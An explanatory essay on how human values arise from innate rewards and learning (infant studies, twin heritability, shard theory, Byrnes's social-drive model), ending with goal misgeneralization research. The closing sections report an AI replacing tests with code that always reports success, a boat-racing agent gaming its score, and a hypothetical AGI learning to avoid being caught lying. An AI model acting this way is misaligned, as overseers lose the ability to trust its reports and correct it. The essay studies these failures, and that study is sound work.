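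The child must also be able to think of both rules, since the size principle only helps her choose between them. A nativist could say that the difference between causing and allowing is part of the innate grammar. Nichols could answer that a child needs the distinction to understand all kinds of events, most of them unrelated to morality.

These experiments measured whether people knew what a rule forbade, which they could learn without caring about the rule. An anthropologist, for example, could use the size principle to learn the rules of a society whose morality she found appalling.

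### Helpers, hinderers and newborns

Babies have had little moral instruction, so psychologists have looked for signs of moral judgment in them. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a scene in which a wooden shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

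The largest attempt to repeat this experiment did not reproduce its result. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that test infants, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them, aged 5½ to 10½ months, in the results. Only 49.34% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. When the thing on the hill was a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance either.

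A wider review, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, is more encouraging. It combines 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old and estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly. That is above chance but far below the 93% found in 2007. Larger studies found smaller effects. This often happens when researchers don't publish small studies that find nothing, but the review found no evidence of this bias.

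Results also differed between live shows and films, but film can't be the whole reason for the failures. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found that babies who watched recorded puppet shows online looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet acted out of character in one of five scenes, the evidence for a preference became mixed or disappeared. Real people are rarely as consistent as these puppets, so this ability may not help an 11-month-old much in judging people. In *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin discusses her recent struggles to repeat classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

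The strongest evidence for something innate comes from much younger babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-olds two looping animations side by side. In one, a gray ball kept failing to climb a slope until another ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. On average, 18 newborns looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds and the hindering for 30.1 seconds. Another 18 newborns watched animations in which the pushed ball never moved by itself, and they showed no reliable preference overall.

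Newborns also looked longer at a ball that approached another than at one that avoided it. The researchers then repeated the helping experiment with a plan they had registered in advance and got nearly the same result. In all three experiments, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier scene.

A five-day-old baby can hardly have learned what helping looks like. But the samples were small, all the babies came from one hospital in Sicily, and the repeat study had no comparison group because the lead researcher was changing universities and lost access to newborns. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the babies may have preferred to watch balls whose movements were aligned, without making any moral judgment. A preference for helpers at five days but not at eight months would be surprising, though looking at a scene and reaching for a character may depend on different abilities.

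The researchers suggest that parts of the visual cortex may recognize social interactions without having learned to. That would count against Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex starts out useless. But they recorded only where the babies looked, and an innate detector in the brainstem would explain that equally well.

*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that a baby who sees one character help another concludes that the helper cares about that character, not that the helper is good in general.

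A baby who reaches for a helper shows a preference, which is closer to caring than stating a rule would be. But the preference is only about whom to be near, and a completely selfish creature would also benefit from staying near helpful ones. Longer looking is even weaker evidence of caring, because people also stare at things they dislike. None of these experiments tested whether the babies themselves would help.

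### Twins and the influence of home

Twin studies measure how adults and older children differ in their attitudes and character. As *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* explains, identical twins share nearly all their DNA and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds share a home if they grow up together. Researchers compare how similar the two kinds of twins are to divide the differences between people into three parts. In a simple version of the calculation, I is the correlation between identical twins and F the correlation between fraternal twins:

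- **Genes:** 2(I − F)
- **Shared home:** 2F − I
- **The rest:** 1 − I

"The rest" includes anything that makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends, accidents of development and mistakes in filling out the questionnaire.

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations for cooperativeness of 0.59 in 423 pairs of identical twins and 0.40 in 408 pairs of fraternal twins. These correlations imply that genes account for 2 × (0.59 − 0.40) = 38% of the variation, the shared home for 2 × 0.40 − 0.59 = 21%, and everything else for 1 − 0.59 = 41%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for the shared home could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 37%.

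A first language would give a very different result. In a country where some families speak Swedish and others Finnish, nearly all twins raised together would share a first language, whether identical or fraternal. Both correlations would be close to 1, so genes would account for about 0% of the variation and the shared home for about 100%.

| | Genes | Shared home | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language (imagined example) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
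| Cooperativeness | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Self-directedness | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| Persistence | 52% | 0% | 48% |

Children clearly don't get their character from home the way they get a first language. But character isn't the same as values, since people may cooperate without valuing cooperation much.

Studies closer to values have mixed results. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adults, estimates that genes account for 53% of the variation in concern for the environment. Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence in 2017 that differences in moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty) are heritable, but Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates reported strong heritability in 2023.

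The influence of home also depends on the attitude. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compares authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to authority and punish dissent, with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to dominate others. Genes contributed about equally to both. The environment parents provided also influenced their children's authoritarianism, but it had a negligible effect on social dominance orientation, for which individual circumstances mattered most. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* describes the effects of a shared home as usually modest in adulthood, though it mentions attitudes as a possible exception.

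### Why heritable values need not be innate

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait between people that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much of the trait is innate. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because most people with fewer than two lost them through accident or illness. Conversely, the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because genes determined who was female, even though no gene coded for earrings.

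Genes can also influence values through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) scored people on genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and distress, and found that the scores were related to their values. Psychologists often arrange values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite, and the relationship rose and fell in a wave around that circle. One possible explanation is that anxious people learn from experience to value some things more than calm people do, which would not require a gene for any particular value.

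The low figures for the shared home suggest that differences between ordinary homes explain only a modest part of the differences in values between the people who grow up in them. If parents could decide through upbringing what their children would care about, twins from the same home should resemble each other strongly whatever their genes.

However, twin studies can't detect the effects of anything every home in the study has in common. If every family in Sweden successfully taught its children to take turns, that teaching would create no differences between families, so a twin study would miss it. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, raise a similar problem with research on happiness. Studies within countries find almost no effect of the shared environment, but they leave out differences between countries.

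The same home can also affect children differently. If a strict rule makes one twin obedient and the other rebellious, researchers will count the difference under "the rest", even though the rule caused it. And parents can't choose their child's reward function. These studies therefore don't show how much programmers could influence a brain-like AGI, whose rewards and experiences could be far outside the range of human families. But they do make it risky to assume that a loving home would be enough.

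### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller drew on behavior genetics to argue that shard theory leaves too little to genes. The theory holds that people learn their many values from a few simple built-in rewards. Miller said that if genes set up those rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up, but for most behavioral traits it rises. He also cited brain scans that show genetic influence throughout the brain, including the cortex, whereas shard theory assumes that the cortex's fine wiring starts out random.

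Quintin Pope, one of shard theory's creators, guessed in reply that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict any specific heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes also defended the idea that people learn their values. He said genes could determine which areas of the cortex connect to each other, which would show up in brain scans, while learning fills in the details. He wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age. Suppose a woman's innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. If she has a sheltered childhood, she may not hear of them as a child. By adulthood she will have met more people and read more books, so she is much more likely to have found these ideas and embraced them.

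This explanation is plausible in general, but the twin and family study contradicts it for authoritarianism, the example Byrnes chose. The researchers had also expected genetic differences to grow as people found experiences that suited them. Differences in authoritarianism did grow between adolescence and adulthood, but because of environments that twins share with each other and not with their other siblings. Authoritarianism is therefore also an awkward case for Miller, who relied on genetic influence increasing with age.

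Byrnes also pointed out that someone might be fond of a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbor and thousands of other things, and nobody thinks there is a gene for each. Genes may affect a person's taste for sweetness and sense of beauty, while a first kiss beside the river makes them like the river a bit more.

Miller's deeper complaint was that the theory ignores what values evolved to do. An evolutionary psychologist studying jealousy would begin by asking what problem it solved for our ancestors, and Miller thinks researchers tend to stop asking such questions once they label something "learned". He is right that a value can have an evolved function even if each person has to learn it, as Byrnes's imaginary songbird has to learn its song.

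Miller's data are good evidence against the view that a shared upbringing would give two people the same values, but neither Pope nor Byrnes holds that view. The dispute is over whether people inherit certain values or inherit rewards that lead them to learn those values. Heritability could be equally high in either case, so it can't settle the dispute.

### Knowing a norm and caring about it

Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people how strongly they agree with statements. The answers show more than whether people know a norm, since someone can understand a norm and still reject it. But a person may say she values fairness because she knows she is supposed to, so questionnaires are only a rough guide to what people care about.

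Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that a basic way of representing a rule automatically brings some motivation to follow it, because people are built to follow rules in general. If so, moral learning would be much more like language learning, because the same lesson would teach a child a norm and get her to care about it. But the general tendency to follow rules would be innate, and it would presumably make people follow bad rules as well as good ones. A brain-like AGI could learn the same rules without that tendency.

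Even in people, the connection between knowing right from wrong and caring about it can be weak. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reported that a small group of psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

Ordinary children go through a milder version of this. In 2013, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris gave children aged three to eight stickers they could share with another child. Children of all ages said they should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did. In a second experiment, the younger children correctly predicted they would favor themselves, so they hadn't simply planned to share equally and then given in to temptation. Children knew the norm for years before they gave it enough weight to act on it. The change might come from maturing drives, years of praise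 and blame, or a growing concern about what other people think of them.

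## How can built-in rewards attach to concepts that are learned later?

A child who shares her stickers so that her friends will think well of her must find being liked rewarding. If Byrnes is right that people have an innate drive for approval, something in her Steering Subsystem must respond when she gets it. But the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a friend or an opinion. Those concepts form in the part of her brain that learns, and nobody could have predicted which neurons would encode them.

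Marblestone's essay in Asterisk gives an adult example. He would almost certainly feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although evolution can't have put the concept of a scientist in his brainstem. Cognitive scientists use the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of connecting symbols to what they stand for.

### Why genes can't wire fear to the idea of death

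Most people fear death, and it is natural to suppose that evolution gave them a circuit for it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that it couldn't have:

1. To make people afraid whenever they think about death, an innate circuit would need a connection to the neurons that represent death.
2. Those neurons come to represent death only through learning, probably in a cortex that starts out random.
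3. The genome therefore can't specify in advance which neurons they will be or how they will encode the idea.
4. So the genome can't specify the circuit.

Programmers who wanted an AI to value trees would have the same problem, as they would with Byrnes's example of curing Alzheimer's disease.

Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, and of someone with higher status. He makes an exception for direct sensory input. The nerve cells leading from the eye are always in the same place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and releases a reward.

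People may fear death without having a built-in brain circuit for that fear. Someone who enjoys her life and understands death can work out that dying would end everything she enjoys. A commenter on the post compared this fear to the horror anyone would feel at having an arm turned into a balloon animal, even though evolution never prepared people for that.

Concepts might still form in roughly predictable places, as the brain's responses to written words do. Turner objects that the cortex develops very differently in people blind from birth. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet blind people care about others too. But Mahon's team found that areas responding differently to animals and tools are arranged similarly in blind and sighted people, which weakens this objection. Even so, a predictable area wouldn't help much, because it would contain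 a great many concepts, and love for a particular sister requires a connection to the concept of her.

### Could a crude pointer be enough?

Several commenters thought Turner had demanded too much, since an innate circuit could find a concept without an exact definition of it. One suggested, as a deliberately silly example, that the genome could store a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could connect itself to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. A circuit might find the concept of death in a similar way, by looking for something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner replied that such schemes sound plausible but usually fail when tried, and that most of those clues are learned concepts too.

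Another commenter proposed that the brain could store the face it sees most often in infancy and link it to reward. This would usually pick out a parent without needing a concept of a family. Turner agreed that genes could do this, but he didn't count it as locating the concept.

Others pointed to behavior that looks hardwired, such as most people's sexual desire for other people and the common fear of snakes or heights. Exceptions such as fetishes and unusual phobias are what one would expect from a mechanism that uses rough cues to find its target. A later critical review of the post added that animals had elaborate systems regulating hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. The cortex learned to predict the bodily signals from those systems, so its concepts were tied to them from the beginning. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set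 off the body's fear response. Turner conceded that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract ideas.

Turner first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at under 4%, then raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. He cut it to 3% after reading about an old dispute over whether chicks peck by instinct. Pecking turned out to develop from movements that chicks make inside the egg, which made him warier of calling any behavior innate. These figures are hunches, and much of the disagreement is over what counts as direct access. Turner is right that genes can't connect a drive directly to a concept that doesn't exist yet, but they can make it very likely that the drive will end up attached to a particular concept, and experiments on animals show how.

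### Three animals

In each case, an innate detector responds to a simple cue, and its response determines what a learning system learns about. That system develops a much richer representation of the target than the detector has.

A newly hatched chick approaches the first conspicuous moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and soon prefers her to anything else. Biologists call this filial imprinting. In 1985, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark after hatching, then showed them either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed hen. The chicks learned to prefer whichever object they had seen. But in tests a day later, the hen had become more attractive, even to chicks trained on the box. The chicks had apparently learned about one particular object and also had an innate attraction to things that look like hens. Horn and Brian McCabe had already found that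 damage to one region of the forebrain weakened a learned preference for the box more than a preference for the hen, which suggests that the two depend on different parts of the brain.

The innate guide is crude. In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed moving points of light to inexperienced chicks. The chicks preferred points that moved like a walking animal, but they liked a cat's walk as much as a hen's. The guide still works because the first large animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother.

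In a study published in 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys videotapes of another monkey behaving fearfully. They had edited the tapes so that the monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, the monkeys that watched the snake or crocodile tapes had become afraid of those toys, but the others had not become afraid of the flowers or the rabbit.

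The advantage of snakes seems to be specific to fear, rather than a result of snakes being easier to notice. In 1990, Cook and Mineka gave monkeys puzzles in which pictures of snakes or flowers showed where to find food, and the monkeys learned equally fast with both. These monkeys were born with a reaction to another monkey's alarm and a bias toward associating that alarm with snakes, rather than with a full-blown fear of snakes.

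In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn kids. The young animals still had contact with their own species. As adults, the males preferred to socialize and mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after three years of living only with their own. The females also preferred their foster mother's species, but less strongly, and their preference reversed within a year or two.

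If genes gave rams a built-in concept of a ewe as the thing to desire, being raised by a goat shouldn't have mattered. A ram's mother is normally a sheep, so every ram develops the same preference and it looks hardwired. The experiment shows that a trait that develops reliably may still depend on the environment staying the same, though it doesn't identify the innate cue that made the mother so influential.

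The same trick works in software. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that started with a simple detector for events in which one thing moves another. The mover was usually a hand, so the model could learn from these events what hands look like. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the model could then use hands and faces to learn to tell where someone was looking.

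### A spider you can't see

Byrnes thinks that the human brain uses this trick constantly, and that it can make a mere thought rewarding or unpleasant. His fullest account is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he has since also posted as a preprint. His example of a fear of spiders runs as follows:

1. **Detection.** A spider scuttles across the floor. A circuit in the brainstem responds to its shape and movement and makes the person tense. The circuit is crude, so a centipede might set it off, while an odd-looking spider that kept still might not.
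2. **Attention.** The same circuit turns her eyes to the spider and drags her thoughts away from whatever she was daydreaming about.
3. **Learning.** What Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, located mainly in the striatum and amygdala, receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. It learns to predict the brainstem's reaction, keeping the inputs that help and ignoring the rest. Because her attention was on the spider, it connects the reaction with spiders, cobwebs and that corner of the basement, and not with her daydream.
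4. **Generalization.** Later, a friend tells her that there is a spider behind her. She can't see it, but many of the same concepts become active and the predictor responds.
5. **Reward.** Her brainstem has no evidence of its own about what is behind her, so it goes along with the prediction. She feels a real jolt of fear, and her brain sends a real negative reward.

The third step answers Turner's argument. Nobody has to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because the predictor has many inputs and finds the useful ones by trial and error.

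The fifth step is less obviously necessary, but without it the woman's dislike of hidden spiders wouldn't last. She would dislike the thought of one at first, because a value function also generalizes and the thought resembles seeing a spider. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why the dislike would fade. Suppose she deals with spiders by shutting her eyes. If her brain sends a negative reward only when she sees a spider, she gets no punishment with her eyes shut, and she will learn that a spider she can't see is nothing to worry about.

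The learning rule used earlier for sharing food makes the difference clear. Suppose that, because of the resemblance, her value function starts with an estimate of −6 for "spider nearby, eyes shut". The learning rate is 0.5, and nothing else of importance follows, so each experience moves the estimate halfway toward the reward she receives. If the brainstem responds only to what it can see, that reward is 0. If it also responds to the predictor, suppose the reward is −4. (The numbers are invented.)

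| Times she has shut her eyes | Estimate if only seen spiders bring punishment | Estimate if suspected spiders do too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | −3 | −5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −4.25 |
| In the long run | 0 | −4 |

In the middle column, she ends up perfectly content to sit beside a spider with her eyes closed, while in the right-hand column she still has a reason to leave the room. Byrnes calls the right-hand case "generalization upstream of the reward signals", because the brain treats the two situations as alike before it sends the reward, not only afterward when it estimates values. The imagined punishment is smaller than the real one here because people generally react more strongly to a spider they can see than to one that might appear, as Byrnes says in a comment on the post.

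The predictor is a learner too, so after enough false warnings it might stop responding to the thought of spiders in the same way. Byrnes proposes that the brain adjusts this predictor only while the person is paying attention to what she sees. When she is imagining or remembering, the predictor still responds but doesn't learn. His explanation depends heavily on this, but he says he doesn't know exactly how the brainstem would control the rate of learning.

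Some evidence suggests that brains can compute rewards from something learned. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Marblestone reports that some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorized song. The bird's reward therefore depends on a particular tutor's song, which no gene could specify. He also points out that the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of its learning center. The fly's brain at least has suitable wiring for Byrnes's theory, which requires many predictors, each learning from its own signal.

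### From spiders to sympathy

Unlike a spider, a friend's sadness may not have a characteristic look. The friend might be on the phone or hiding the sadness, or might have conveyed it in a letter last week. Byrnes proposes a way the brainstem could respond even in these cases.

Byrnes's account begins with innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, voices and ways of walking. When a detector responds, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). Predictors can learn to do the same, so thinking of someone who isn't there also switches on the flag.

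Suppose the flag comes on when a woman notices her colleague Zoe, who looks stressed. For a fraction of a second, the woman's brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings, but the concept of stress is still active in her cortex because she is thinking about Zoe. A predictor that has learned what the woman's own stress is like responds to that concept. Since the flag is on, her brainstem treats the response as information about Zoe's feelings instead of the woman's own.

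The brainstem must then decide whether Zoe's stress is good or bad news. Byrnes suggests that it keeps track of whether a person is a friend or an enemy, and of how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. As a rough formula:

reward ≈ a × f × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is physiological arousal, which is higher when the stakes are high. Suppose a friendly neighbor (f = 1, a = 1) and a friendly boss (f = 1, a = 3) both look unhappy (p = −2). Seeing the neighbor brings a reward of −2, and seeing the boss brings −6. If the neighbor were an enemy (f = −1), seeing him unhappy would bring +2. Byrnes describes the relationship in words and warns that it isn't purely multiplication, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

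He sorts the results into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is also thinking about you:

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their happiness and suffer with them | Approval Reward: you enjoy being liked and admired |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy picking a fight |

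Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering, but they can also stop the unpleasant feeling by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or not really a person. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. The reward can also respond to the wrong things, as when a child worries about a teddy bear. We would expect such mistakes if the brain identified people by crude cues and learned associations, though other theories of sympathy could explain them too.

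### Approval

Byrnes doesn't think the desire for approval needs a separate circuit. The brain's detectors for other people respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or comes over to say hello. At those moments, the other person is usually thinking about you. If they look pleased, they are probably pleased with you, so the circuit mostly rewards being liked.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), he argues that people can also get this reward just by imagining how they look to someone they admire. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that this is what pride is. This would explain how the girl with the stickers could enjoy sharing when nobody was watching. It would also explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, since a person's approval matters more when interacting with them feels important.

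Researchers from a rival school have reached a similar view of pride. Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported on a 2018 study led by the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and coauthored by Leda Cosmides. Sznycer described pride as "an internal reward" that draws people toward acts others will value. Cosmides said people couldn't rely on finding out what brings approval only after they had acted. Her point fits Byrnes's idea of imagined approval well, but her school believes in specialized innate modules, so agreement about what pride does isn't evidence for his account of how it works.

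One reader asked why Approval Reward would make people punish those who break rules. Someone who admires honest people has a reason to be honest, but she would expect approval for punishing a liar only if she already knew that people who value honesty punish liars. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as missing out on pizza because a sister voted for sushi. Everyone learns from this that anger at an action is a sign of disliking it, so people can then use anger to show their friends what they stand for. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation still depends on a mechanism for turning people into enemies, which Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail.

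### How much of this is conjecture?

Byrnes calls the crude detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the claim that the brain uses attention to control learning and to read other people's feelings. He says his account of the particular social drives is much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he also warned that he was only trying to show what kind of algorithm researchers should look for.

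Two experiments with rats fit the theory but don't settle whether it's right. Cristina Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed a trapped rat, but only if they were friendly toward it. Byrnes admits that the rats might just innately like the squeaks of a happy rat, which wouldn't require them to represent what the other rat feels.

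In 2023, Millidge argued for a simpler explanation of empathy, in which a learned model of reward naturally generalizes from one's own pain to someone else's without any special machinery. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta. A child who watches another child get hurt feels no pain herself. With only a value function to generalize, she would soon learn the difference and stop caring, just as the woman with her eyes shut would stop worrying about the spider. This is a good argument that resemblance alone can't sustain sympathy, but it doesn't show that Byrnes's circuit does, since other people's happiness often brings ordinary benefits that could also sustain it.

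### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope offer a different account in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They start from the inaccessibility argument and ask how much simple rewards could do without access to learned concepts.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who tastes juice. An innate circuit detects sugar and sends a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led up to it, such as reaching for a pouch of juice in front of her. At first she reaches only when she can see the pouch. As her world-model improves, the same motive can make her toddle to the kitchen, because she now knows where the juice is. Pope and Turner call such a motive a shard, meaning a set of learned tendencies that become active in situations like those in which they were rewarded. An adult has a great many shards, and several may influence a single decision.

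A shard concerned with juice makes the child want juice, not reward. This could explain why most people wouldn't want to live with an electrode stimulating their reward centers, since few of their existing motives would favor it. It could also explain why someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child gives little to distant strangers. She learned to help in situations that resemble the sight of a child in trouble but not an appeal from a charity.

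Pope and Turner also argue that their shard theory counts against some claims about human behavior, such as the claim that people become timid around tall sunflowers. It is hard to think of a history of rewards that would teach people this, whereas one could invent a story about ancestral sunflowers to explain almost any behavior. The test is useful but loose, because a person's history contains so many rewards that one can usually find some that fit a real observation. Miller's objection that the theory leaves too little to genes was partly about which histories its creators considered.

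Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that the cortex starts out more or less random, that it builds its world-model by prediction, and that innate rewards turn some of its concepts into values. They didn't reach these views entirely independently, since Turner links his post to a related one by Byrnes and thanks him for feedback.

Turner, Pope and Byrnes differ over how complex the built-in rewards need to be. Turner expects the innate circuits to be relatively simple, and Pope expects most high-level goals to emerge from such circuits and a person's surroundings. Byrnes thinks people have dozens of innate drives, including social ones that depend on what a person is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, and he thinks the human drives behind morality are not behaviorist. Shard theory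 allows rewards that depend on thoughts but doesn't give them a central role.

They also emphasize different reasons why an acquired value lasts or fades. Byrnes holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire unless it keeps matching a real pattern in the rewards. Pope and Turner stress that established motives can persist because a person avoids experiences that would change what she cares about. Byrnes accepts that this happens, as when people refuse an addictive drug, so the difference is partly one of degree.

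A recent experiment bears on both disagreements. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college reported that people came to care more about someone whose joy had been linked to rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. This looks like a small shard forming from a simple reward, and its persistence seems at odds with quick unlearning. But the participants presumably already had whatever social instincts humans have. Once the link had made the other person seem like a friend, Sympathy Reward could have sustained their caring. To separate the theories, researchers would need a learner with simple rewards and no social instincts, which rules out ordinary human volunteers.

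## Why might learned values be hard to predict?

A ram raised by a goat grows up preferring goats, although it has the same genes as any other ram. Someone who tried to predict its preferences from its innate drives alone would get them wrong. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have a similar problem. They would know its reward function exactly, because they wrote it, but the AGI's values would also depend on its experiences and how it generalized from them.

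### When the rewards are wrong, and when they are right

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles hitting them instead of finishing the race. This is an example of specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high score for behavior its designers didn't want because they rewarded the wrong thing. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions a more recent version, in which an AI is rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests and earns the reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

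Goal misgeneralization can happen even if every reward is correct. The agent learns a goal that earns full reward in training, then pursues it in a new situation where that goal no longer matches what the designers intended. It then scores badly on its reward function, whereas an agent that games its specification scores well.

In practice, it can be hard to separate wrong rewards from right rewards that teach the wrong lesson. Suppose programmers punish an AGI whenever they catch it lying. If they miss some lies, the rewards are wrong, because successful lies go unpunished. If they catch every lie, the rewards are right, but the AGI could still learn to avoid getting caught instead of to avoid lying. It would then start lying when it met people who were easier to fool.

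Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would tend to misgeneralize because it would judge its plans with its value function, which can diverge from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. An AGI that is good at inventing things will constantly think of plans unlike anything it has experienced.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

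The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its rewards had been correct throughout, but they couldn't distinguish between several goals:

| Goal the agent might learn | Reward in a training level | What it does if the coin is halfway along |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | Goes to the coin |
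| Move right | 10 | Runs to the end |
| Reach the wall | 10 | Runs to the wall |

Because all three goals earn the same reward, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues think networks tend to learn whichever goal is easier for them, and moving right appears to be easier than looking for a coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could go on to collect coins anywhere in it.

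Other games need more variety in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a virtual mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a game with cheese on a dish.

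They also proved that a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a perfect score in any maze is 1, the worst is 0, and 3% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner will lose at most 0.03 on average. If training stops when the mouse is within 0.05 of the best possible average, it could easily stop with this mouse. The mouse would then fail badly if most later mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A training method that seeks out the mazes where the mouse does worst was more reliable, though it also failed in some cases.

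The CoinRun agent had a separate actor and critic, and they learned different things. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right, past the positions its critic valued most, in all 114 cases where it got that far. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic's values would have predicted its behavior wrongly. In a brain-like AGI, the actor and critic might agree more because, unlike the CoinRun agent, the AGI would plan with a world-model and use its critic to choose between plans.

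### Same training, different goals

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. Its choices seemed to depend more on color than on shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a simpler maze. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem. A computer stores a picture as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and it makes yellow from red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the red or only at the green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the gem had learned to look for red, which a green line doesn't contain.

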